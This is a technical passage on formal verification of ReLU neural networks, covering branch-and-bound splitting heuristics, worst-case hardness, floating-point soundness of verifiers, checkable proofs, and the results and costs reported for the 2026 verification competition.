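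The multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. Suppose a third unit has the pre-activation x1 - 0.5 and the case assumes that it is active. Then x1 would have to be both at least 0.5 and at most 0. Giving the first two constraints the multiplier b/2 and the third the multiplier b adds 0.5·b to the bound, whatever the input. The bound rises without limit as b grows, so it eventually becomes positive and the verifier drops the case.

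Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed ranges of the hidden units, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with its split constraints, and that β-CROWN with unit splitting is complete. On the smallest of their three CIFAR-10 networks, an earlier verifier, which solves a linear program for each case, examined about 1,000 cases per problem on average and left 36% of the problems undecided, while β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per problem and left 3% undecided.

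Splitting also proved more images than the joint relaxations did. On the nine-layer MNIST network for which DeepPoly proved 259 images and OptC2V proved 528, β-CROWN proved 735 of the 911 images that an attack couldn't refute. The gain doesn't come from splitting alone, because for small networks like this one the β-CROWN team first spent part of the time tightening some of the ranges with mixed-integer programs. The result still suggests that bounding many cases loosely can work better than bounding one case carefully.

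### Choosing what to split

The order of the splits can greatly change how many cases a complete verifier has to check, though not its final verdict. A common rule, called BaBSR like the earlier verifier, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would raise the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the units with the best estimates, computes bounds for both states of each, and splits the unit with the best result. On the smallest network above, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced β-CROWN's average from about 510,000 cases to 208,000.

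Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* that splitting the input region into a finite number of well-chosen parts eliminates the linear program's error, but that choosing the single unit whose split reduces this error the most is NP-hard. They therefore minimise an upper limit on the error instead, which gives a simple formula for networks with one hidden layer. Their rule did better than FSB on moderately sized problems and about as well on large, deep networks.

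For each unit, Li, Song and Li multiply the upper line's error at the spurious candidate by the unit's effect on the bound, then split the unit with the largest product. They ignore errors in the lower lines because α-CROWN can reduce those by adjusting the slopes, whereas the upper line is fixed once the range is known. Leaving out the lower-line errors reduced the average number of cases from 976 to 9 on the problems that both versions solved for one deep CIFAR-10 network.

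The comparison with other rules is less clear-cut:

| CIFAR-10 network | BaBSR: mean (median) cases | Li, Song and Li | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) |
| Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) |
| Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) |

The medians show that half of the problems need few or no splits, so a small number of very hard problems determines the means. On the wide network, the new rule has a slightly lower median than BaBSR but a much higher mean. FSB needs the fewest cases throughout, but it needs more computation to choose each split.

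Looking even further ahead may help. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate two successive splits before choosing one. They do this only near the start of the search, where a bad choice affects everything that follows. In Marabou, this raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark, and from 82 to 94 out of 120 on another. On four MNIST networks, with 500 problems each, the change ranged from 3 fewer problems solved to 11 more. In α,β-CROWN, where FSB already looks one split ahead, the method mainly reduced solving time, by 15% to 24% on proofs that needed splitting.

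A simulated split can also show that a different unit is stable over the whole input region. Suppose a later unit in the example network has the pre-activation 2·h1 - (x1 + x2). Interval arithmetic puts this between -2 and 6, so the unit seems unstable. But if the first unit is active, the expression equals x1 + x2, which is then at least 0. If the first unit is inactive, the expression equals -(x1 + x2), which is also at least 0. The later unit is active in both cases, so the verifier never has to split it.

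### Why the worst case is hard

No choice of splits is likely to avoid exponential growth on every network, because a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles that computer scientists believe to be hard.

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that make every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "a or b or not c", so at least one of the three must be true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

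Wurm turns any such puzzle into a network. The building block is a function that leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and moves all others to the nearest limit:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1))

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and the construction has three stages:

- For each variable x, one unit computes f(2x - 1), which stands for "x is true", and another computes f(1 - 2x), which stands for "x is false". At most one of them is positive.
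- For each clause, a unit adds up the three values that the clause mentions and applies f.
- If there are q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause values - (q - 1)).

If some assignment satisfies the puzzle, setting each input to 1 for true and 0 for false gives every clause the value 1, so the output is q - (q - 1) = 1.

Now suppose that no assignment satisfies every clause. Any input, including one with fractional values, gives an assignment if we count values above 0.5 as true and all others as false. This assignment must fail at least one clause, and the three values in that clause are all 0. The remaining clauses add up to at most q - 1, so the output is 0.

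Suppose class B's score is this output and class A's score is always 0.5. Then the claim "every input gets class A" has a counterexample exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. The network needs only a few units for each variable and clause, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Every false rule also has a short certificate, as explained earlier, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed in 2017. Wurm showed that deciding whether a rule holds, meaning that no counterexample exists, is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as showing that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution.

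These results concern the worst case, and networks trained on images or sensor data may be much easier to verify. The competition does include some problems of the hard kind in its SAT ReLU benchmark, which consists of networks built from 100 random 3-SAT puzzles. The puzzles have 2 to 100 variables, and half of them have a solution.

### The 2026 competition

The regular track of the 2026 competition contained 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. These are the results of the four leading tools and of SuperSimple, which came ninth:

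| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |

α,β-CROWN gave a verdict on 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, which came close, was new software that its developers wrote with the AI coding tool Claude Code in two months. It includes its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

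SuperSimple is a deliberately simple baseline by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers. It searches for a counterexample with PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if neither proves the property. SuperSimple refuted 85% as many properties as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many. An ordinary attack could therefore find most of the counterexamples in the competition, and the tools differ mainly in how many properties they can prove.

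Splitting probably explains much of this gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. SuperSimple entered 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN entered 24. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, and α,β-CROWN uses joint constraints and mixed-integer programs as well as splitting.

The choice of problems also puts the baseline at a disadvantage. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that plain CROWN could already prove, and it did much the same for a benchmark of vision transformers. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, consists of problems from earlier years with each network rewritten to compute the same function using more unstable units. The correct verdict stays the same, but a verifier has more units to split.

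## Whether a verdict can be trusted

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round most results, both when they run a verifier and when they run the network. Verifiers are also large programs, and large programs have bugs. A verdict of "proved" can therefore be wrong even if the method is correct.

### Three calculations that can disagree

Most neural networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits. Neighbouring numbers in this format are about 1.2 × 10^-7 apart between 1 and 2, and twice as far apart between 2 and 4. When a result falls between two of these numbers, the computer normally rounds it to the nearer one.

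This matters when the margin is close to zero. In the example network, let t be 2.00000001. The true minimum margin is t - 2, or 10^-8, so class A wins everywhere. At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 7 × 10^-8, the exact activations are 1.00000007 and 0.99999993. In 32-bit arithmetic they become about 1.00000012 and 0.99999994, and t becomes 2. The margin then depends on the format and on the order of the steps:

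| Calculation | Margin of A |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.00000001 |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 0.00000001 |
| 32-bit, subtracting h1 and then h2 | -0.00000006 |
| 32-bit, adding h1 and h2 first | 0 |

A proof that class A always wins in a region would be correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but a program that runs the network in 32-bit arithmetic can still return class B for an input in that region.

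Rounding can also lead a verifier to a false proof. Let t be 1.99999999 and the region be the single point x1 = 1, x2 = 5 × 10^-8. The true margin is -10^-8, so the property is false. 32-bit arithmetic rounds t to 2, h1 to 1 and h2 to about 0.99999994. The calculated margin is about 6 × 10^-8, so a verifier that relied on it would report a proof.

The theorems in the earlier sections concern only the network in exact arithmetic, not the verifier's rounded calculation or the network as it runs on a particular device.

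### Rounding in the safe direction

In interval arithmetic, outward rounding prevents such false proofs. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval still contains the exact value. In the last example, the lower limit of t becomes about 1.99999988, and the upper limits of h1 and h2 become about 1.00000012 and 1. The lower limit of the margin is then about -2.4 × 10^-7, which is negative, so the verifier no longer reports a proof.

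Linear programs need a different remedy, because an LP solver allows small constraint violations and returns only approximate multipliers. Neumaier and Shcherbina described one in 2004. The verifier discards the solver's minimum and uses the multipliers to compute a new bound, which holds even if they are inaccurate.

Suppose the program minimises c·v subject to Av ≤ b, and each variable vᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Take the solver's multipliers y and replace any negative ones by zero. With exact multipliers, the vector r = c + Aᵀy would cancel out or leave only terms that the variables' limits account for. With approximate ones, it contains small leftovers as well. But for every feasible v:

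c·v = r·v - y·(Av) ≥ r·v - y·b

Each term rᵢvᵢ is smallest at one end of the range of vᵢ, so the verifier can add up these minimums and subtract y·b. If it rounds each step so that the result can only get lower, the result is a valid lower bound whatever the solver returned.

In the example network, the correct multiplier for each of the two upper lines is 1. Suppose the solver returns 0.999 for both. Without correction, these multipliers give a lower bound of t - 2.997 on the margin, which is invalid because the linear program's true minimum is t - 3. The safe calculation keeps the leftover terms, -0.001·h1 and -0.001·h2. Each activation is at most 2, so together these terms lower the bound by at most 0.004, to t - 3.001. This bound is valid and is 0.001 below the true minimum.

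Two attacks published in 2021 showed that these precautions matter. Zombori and colleagues built networks that caused numerical errors inside a mixed-integer solver, so verifiers that relied on the solver reported false proofs. Jia and Rinard exploited the difference in precision between the verifier and the running network. *No Soundness in the Real World* notes that sound bound propagation isn't vulnerable to the first kind of attack, because it doesn't rely on such a solver.

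### The network as deployed

Outward rounding makes a verifier's statement correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that the statement does not always hold for the program running on a given device.

The main reason is that the order of additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 + 1 + 2^24 - 2^24 from left to right is exact at every step and gives 2. A device that starts with 2^24 + 1 rounds that sum to 2^24, because the next number in the format is 2^24 + 2. It loses the second 1 in the same way and ends with 0. A verifier that adds from left to right computes the interval [2, 2] even with outward rounding, because none of its steps needs rounding.

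Parallel hardware and software libraries set the order of additions themselves, and it can change from one run to the next. Interval arithmetic remains sound if the verifier uses exactly the same order, precision and rounding as the device. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the lowest result. The paper proves that simple rules, such as adding the numbers in decreasing order, don't always find it, and conjectures that finding it is NP-hard.

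To test existing verifiers, researchers added hidden units to a digit network trained with Wong and Kolter's method. These units detect the precision of the arithmetic or the order of additions and can make the network give wrong answers. One modified network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

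The team then ran ten verifier configurations, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the change triggered by precision. Of the three networks that reacted to the order of additions, all ten configurations detected the easiest, four detected the second and none detected the hardest.

Someone has to build such a network on purpose. The hardest one didn't misbehave in any of the eight environments tested. The result matters most when a network comes from an untrusted supplier. For an ordinary network, the main danger is a very small margin, as in the example with t = 2.00000001.

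A verifier can allow for this danger if it knows the precision. For a plain sum of n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about (n - 1)·2^-24 times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. In the sum with 2^24, this allowance is about 6, so the range would include 0. But adding such an allowance at every unit loosens the bounds, and the formula doesn't cover some fast convolution algorithms, which don't compute plain sums.

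### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of C code with known correct verdicts. The code ranged from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

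The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), for example, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The interval arithmetic rule for activation functions assumes that they never decrease, so even this basic step can be slightly wrong for the code that runs.

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for the standard mathematical library, but supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh helped little. The tools have improved over the years, most of them markedly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

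For now, networks of useful size can be analysed only in idealised form, because the tools that analyse the real code can't handle them.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verdict can also be wrong because of a bug in the verifier rather than rounding, and one way to catch such a bug is to have the verifier output its proof. As shown earlier, a list of multipliers proves a bound. By Farkas' lemma, multipliers can also prove that a problem is infeasible. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying the inequalities by some choice of nonnegative numbers and adding them gives a contradiction.

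The proof for t = 2.5 by unit splitting has three cases. In each, the verifier assumes a violation, 2.5 ≤ h1 + h2, and adds these inequalities to it:

| Case | Inequalities added | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First unit inactive | h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≤ 2 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | h1 ≤ x1 + x2, h2 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| Both active | h1 ≤ x1 + x2, h2 ≤ x1 - x2, and x1 ≤ 1 twice | 2.5 ≤ 2 |

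Checking this takes a few additions per case, plus a test that the cases cover every combination of active and inactive units. The limit h2 ≤ 2 in the first row needs a separate proof, because the inputs limit the pre-activation to 2, but extending that limit to the ReLU's output isn't a linear step.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added this to Marabou, the verifier also used in the splitting experiments. Marabou records a tree whose branches are the splits and whose leaves hold the multipliers. Where a limit passes through a ReLU, the tree stores a lemma along with the rule that justifies it, taken from a fixed list of permitted rules. A separate checker confirms that each split covers both states and tests every lemma and leaf. The checker needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

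The verifier Marabou may tighten thousands of limits while it works on one problem, and saving a proof of each would use too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead store one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower limit and one for its upper limit. When a limit tightens, Marabou updates the matching list so that its multipliers can be used to derive the new limit directly from the original constraints.

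The team tested the method on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported 113 proofs, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves and accepted 97 of the 113 proofs in full. A solver with more reliable arithmetic, cvc5, then showed that none of the rejected leaves contained a violation, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, even though some of the multipliers were wrong.

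Recording the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than finding them. But the team switched off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs, except for preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the recording starts. A bug in preprocessing could therefore still lead to a false verdict.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the proofs can also become very large, since they grow with the number of splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes facts that aren't used to derive the final contradiction. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

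### Who checks the checker?

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that recorded proofs make the problem of trust much smaller, because only the proof checker has to be proved correct. Proving the whole verifier correct is usually intractable. Marabou's original checker was an ordinary C++ program that could have its own bugs and rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language that also supports formal proofs about programs written in it.

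Other researchers try to prove parts of a verifier correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the component of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides up the input region, using Dafny, a language whose compiler checks such proofs automatically. A proof of this kind covers every future run of the component, whereas a recorded proof covers one verdict. The Dafny proof does not cover the rest of the verifier, however.

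Marabou's proof format is specific to how Marabou works. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer designed a format that suits most verifiers that split units. A proof lists only the final cases, such as "unit 4 active and unit 2 inactive", without multipliers. Their checker confirms that the cases form a complete tree, then uses the solver Gurobi to show that none contains a violation. It has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT.

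*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports a test on 400 true properties of 16 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds to verify each property and check its proof. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. Much of this difference comes from the verifiers, since Marabou proved fewer properties. A fairer comparison of the checkers used 54 problems that Marabou had verified, where the slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one.

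Across several configurations of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the new checker confirmed 93.7% to 99.4% of the proofs. Some cases were too hard for the solver, so the unconfirmed proofs were not necessarily wrong. Duong and colleagues call the overhead of recording a proof minimal but give no figure. Their claim is plausible because the verifier only has to save a list of splits it has already made.

This design relies heavily on Gurobi. A final case may still contain hundreds of unstable units, so Gurobi has to solve a mixed-integer program and redo some of the verifier's work. The check can catch a bug in the verifier's splitting or bounding code, but it could repeat a numerical error because Gurobi also uses rounded arithmetic. Multipliers are more convincing evidence because a checker can use them to add up the inequalities in exact fractions.

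### Problems with known answers

A simpler test is to give verifiers problems whose answers the testers already know, such as those with errors that Zhou and colleagues planted. The 2026 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems based on this idea, on a feedforward and a residual network. The designers used only common operations so that most tools could take part.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, a framework for building networks that provably give a region one class but make this hard for a verifier to prove. While planted errors reveal false proofs, properties known to be true reveal false counterexamples and how often a verifier fails to find a proof that exists.

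One construction uses pairs of units that share the same weighted sum s but have different biases. For instance, ReLU(s + 0.5) - ReLU(s) is never negative, but when s ranges from -1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of -1 and the triangle relaxation gives -0.25. If the margin is this difference plus 0.1, it is always positive, but neither method can prove it without splitting. A large network can contain many such pairs.

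In a second construction, units placed in front of an arbitrary network map every input in the box to the same point. If an input x lies between α and β, then ReLU(α - x) + ReLU(x - β) is zero, so adding it to a constant leaves the constant unchanged. The network's output therefore can't vary within the box, however deep the rest of the network is.

A third uses concave margins like that of the example network, so evaluating the corners of the box gives the answer. (A fourth finds the largest safe box with a mixed-integer solver and then makes the box slightly smaller. Its answers are less independent than the others because they rely on the solver.)

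Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers with the framework and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug in widely used tools. Ordinary benchmarks can miss such faults because, when a problem is unsolved and has no known counterexample, they can't be used to check whether a claimed proof is right.

### The competition's rule for counterexamples

Rounding also complicates checking a counterexample. Earlier competitions allowed an input to lie outside the region by a small tolerance. Two opposite answers could then both be correct, since one tool might prove the property for the stated region while another found a counterexample just outside it.

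Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must lie in the region exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and sort the result:

- If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It also shows that any tool that reported a proof was wrong.
- If they violate it only when the organisers allow an error of up to 10^-4, the tool still gets full points. But this result can't be used against a tool that reported a proof.

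For example, if t is 2.00005, class A wins everywhere in the example region, with a minimum margin of 0.00005. A tool gets full points whether it proves this or gives (1, 0) as a counterexample.

The organisers acknowledge that the rule can't remove the problem completely, because their own program also rounds. With t = 2.00000001, the program might calculate a negative margin at the input x2 = 7 × 10^-8. The competition would then accept the counterexample and penalise a tool whose proof was correct in exact arithmetic. Using a fixed software version makes such borderline decisions repeatable, though they can still be wrong.

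### Errors in 2026

The competition report counts incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. These are the figures for the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The list contains no errors for Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v or Bright.

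A tool's total doesn't show how many of its proofs were false. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them, and has since fixed it. NeuralSAT's 94 cases equal about 3.6% of the 2,637 problems it solved. They could be false proofs, faulty counterexamples or a mixture.

A low error count is also weaker evidence than it seems, because under the competition's rules a false proof is normally detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches for the extremes of the network's output. If it finds no violation, it may report a proof, although its developer says such verdicts are unsound. It received credit for 204 of them, and the table lists only two errors.

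Vibecheck, the tool written with an AI coding agent, has a clean record, but its proofs have been tested less thoroughly than its counterexamples. The counterexamples are solid evidence because the organisers ran the network on them. A false proof would have counted as an error if α,β-CROWN or another tool had refuted the property, but it could have gone unnoticed if no tool had.

Some tools check themselves for such errors. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the bounds it has calculated. A value outside its bounds reveals a fault even if the final verdict is right. The competition's organisers plan to explore scoring tools against known answers where these exist. In the longer term, they aim to require a checkable proof with every verdict of "proved".

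## What verification costs compared with a forward pass

Verifiers and forward passes both mostly multiply numbers by the network's weights, so counting multiplications gives a common measure of how much computation each takes.

### Counting multiplications

An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units each and 5 outputs. The number of weights M is 5·50 + 5·(50·50) + 50·5 = 13,000. A forward pass uses each weight once, so it takes 13,000 multiplications.

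Interval arithmetic uses each weight twice, once for a lower limit and once for an upper, so it takes as much computation as two forward passes.

In linear bound propagation, carrying one bound from the output back to the input takes about as much computation as one forward pass. Proving that the network always chooses a given advisory requires bounds on four margins. If interval arithmetic supplies the ranges of the hidden units, the total is about six forward passes.

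Ranges from interval arithmetic can make the final bound much looser in a deep network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They divided networks between two graphics processors and used interval arithmetic for some of the hidden ranges to limit communication between them. The lower bounds dropped by up to 5.6 for networks labelled 256×4 and by 792 for one labelled 256×6.

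The tighter method computes two backward bounds for every hidden unit. A bound that starts in layer 3 takes fewer multiplications than one that starts in layer 6, because it has fewer earlier layers to cross. For the ACAS Xu network, computing all the bounds takes about 2.7 million multiplications, or roughly 200 forward passes. In general, a network with L hidden layers of w units each needs the equivalent of about w(L - 2) forward passes. For a deep network, this is close to n, the number of hidden units. α-CROWN repeats at least part of this work at every gradient step.

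LP tightening solves two linear programs per unit. Interval arithmetic already gives exact ranges in the first hidden layer, which leaves 500 programs for the other 250 units, plus four for the margins. The computation each program needs depends on the solver. If each program takes 1,000 steps and each step takes as much computation as a forward pass, the total is equivalent to about 500,000 forward passes. This estimate is somewhat high, since the programs for early layers are smaller.

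A complete search over s unstable units can end in as many as 2^s cases, which is about a million for 20 units. If the verifier keeps the hidden ranges and recomputes only the four margins in each final case, the search takes about 4 million passes.

| Calculation for an ACAS Xu network | Multiplications | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 13,000 | 1 |
| Interval arithmetic | 26,000 | 2 |
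| Bound propagation, hidden ranges from intervals | 78,000 | 6 |
| Bound propagation for every hidden unit | 2.7 million | 200 |
| LP tightening, 1,000 steps per program | 6.5 billion | 500,000 |
| Full search over 20 unstable units | 53 billion | 4 million |

The counts exclude additions and the time needed to move data. They also include no reduction in the verifier's work for stable units. A graphics processor can compute the bounds for a whole layer together, so arithmetic equal to 200 forward passes need not take 200 times as long as one pass.

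Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) describe the same division between methods in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*. The computation needed for bound propagation grows polynomially with layer widths and linearly with the number of passes. They also state that any complete verifier must take exponential time on some networks. Known hardness results don't establish this, because proving it would settle whether P equals NP.

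### From days to seconds

The ACAS Xu properties have the longest record of measured times. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check the first property, which limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, on all 45 networks. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in 394,517 seconds, more than four and a half days, and timed out on the other four. In the 2026 competition, Vibecheck proved it for all 45, in 3.3 to 5.4 seconds each.

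Properties 5 to 10 concern one network each:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ("strong right") | 5.4 hours | 5.9 seconds | proved |
| 6 | 50.1 hours | 8.4 seconds | proved |
| 7 | ran out of time | 1.5 seconds | refuted |
| 8 | 11.1 hours | 1.3 seconds | refuted |
| 9 | 27.7 hours | 4.8 seconds | proved |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 4.6 seconds | proved |

(The competition's running times carry problem numbers instead of property names. This table assumes that the last six problems follow the order of the properties, which fits their verdicts.)

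Property 7 is that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The property is false, but Reluplex timed out before disproving it.

Vibecheck ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but faster hardware explains only part of the gain. The tool nnenum proved property 6 in 36 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. Even if all 64 were busy throughout, nnenum used less than 40 minutes of processor time, compared with 50 hours for Reluplex.

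The competition allowed 116 seconds per problem. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. One of the harder problems took each tool between 13 and 18 seconds.

To prove property 6, Reluplex made 548,496 splits, about as many as a full search over 19 of the network's 300 units.

The size of the region matters as much as the network. Katz and colleagues also put boxes of five sizes around single inputs and asked whether the class could change. For one input, Reluplex proved that it could not in all five boxes:

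| Box extends in each direction by | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

A box ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long, because a wider box needs more splits.

### The networks verified in 2026

The competition covers networks with anything from a hundred parameters to 138 million. This selection gives the number of problems that α,β-CROWN decided:

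| Network | Parameters | Property | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | stability of the controlled system | 80 of 80 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | one class for a box of sentence embeddings | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | correct advisories in operating ranges | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same class under small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | same class under small pixel changes | 36 of 45 |
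| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same class under small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | same class under changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image network with more than 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the network's units stable. The drone benchmark has the smallest network in the table, yet only two tools decided all 80 of its problems, and the next best decided 9. Its regions cover a range of physical states rather than the neighborhood of one input.

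The type of network also affects verification. In the traffic-sign networks, many weights and activations can only be -1 or 1. No tool proved any property of these networks, and all 36 of α,β-CROWN's verdicts on them were counterexamples.

The vision transformers are much smaller than those in ordinary use, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and they use a simpler component in place of the standard layer normalisation. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because nearly all the images with known counterexamples had been removed.

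For wide networks, a verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its weights take up about 4 gigabytes, but the calculation needed 26.8 gigabytes at its peak. Dividing the calculation between two graphics processors halved the peak memory but, as described above, gives looser bounds for deeper networks. In another scheme, each processor stores half of the weights and assembles one layer at a time. This gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to obtain a complete proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, and this scheme does not divide the slopes.

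Results for language models are weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when its input changes slightly. The method estimates how strongly the output reacts to the input and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at a radius of 0.002, but tests found that some of the certificates were false. With a factor of 2, the tests found no false certificates, but the share certified fell to 40%. Because the factor comes from experiments on 150 samples, these certificates are not proofs like those for the other networks.

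### One proof and many forward passes

Verification takes many more operations than a forward pass, but a proof covers infinitely many inputs instead of one. The grid test in the first section took 2,662,704 forward passes, about five times the estimate for LP tightening and two thirds of the estimate for a full search over 20 units, and it still left the points between grid points unchecked. A finer grid would take more passes, whereas the computation needed for a proof doesn't depend on a grid.

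A forward pass always returns a class, and its running time hardly varies. A verifier checks only a region that someone has already chosen, and it may stop without determining whether the network gives that whole region one class.

### Three ways to use a network

Someone running a classifier can verify boxes in advance and check whether each new input falls inside one. They can instead verify a box around each input as it arrives, or classify the inputs without any guarantee.

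Suppose a network the size of ACAS Xu has to handle a million inputs. Assume the computer does a billion multiplications or comparisons per second, so a forward pass takes 13 microseconds. Assume also that verifying one box takes 5 seconds, roughly Vibecheck's time for the properties above. For the first option, assume 10,000 boxes cover 84.4% of the inputs, the same share of the input space that 10,000 boxes covered in Thrun's robot-arm experiment, which also had five input variables.

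| Use | Work in advance | Work for a million inputs | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only classify | none | 13 seconds | none |
| Verify a box around each input | none | 58 days | all |
| Verify 10,000 boxes, then look inputs up | 14 hours | about 2 minutes | 84.4% |
| The same, then verify around the remaining inputs | 14 hours | 9 days | all |

The lookup time assumes that every input is compared with all ten limits of all 10,000 boxes. "Covered" in the second and fourth rows means the verifier checks a box around the input. If it finds a counterexample or reaches no verdict, that input has no guarantee.

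Verifying K boxes in advance takes K checks, and each later input that the boxes cover saves one check. If they cover a share c of the inputs, verifying in advance saves time overall after K/c inputs, assuming all checks take equally long and lookup time is negligible. With 10,000 boxes and 84.4% coverage, that is about 11,850 inputs.

Later boxes need more inputs to break even than early ones. In Thrun's experiment, the first 1,000 boxes covered 61.6% of the space, so they break even after about 1,620 inputs. The next 9,000 added only 22.8 percentage points and need about 39,500. Finding a good box also takes more than one check, because the search enlarges the box step by step. At 20 checks per box, the break-even point for all 10,000 boxes rises from 11,850 to 237,000 inputs.

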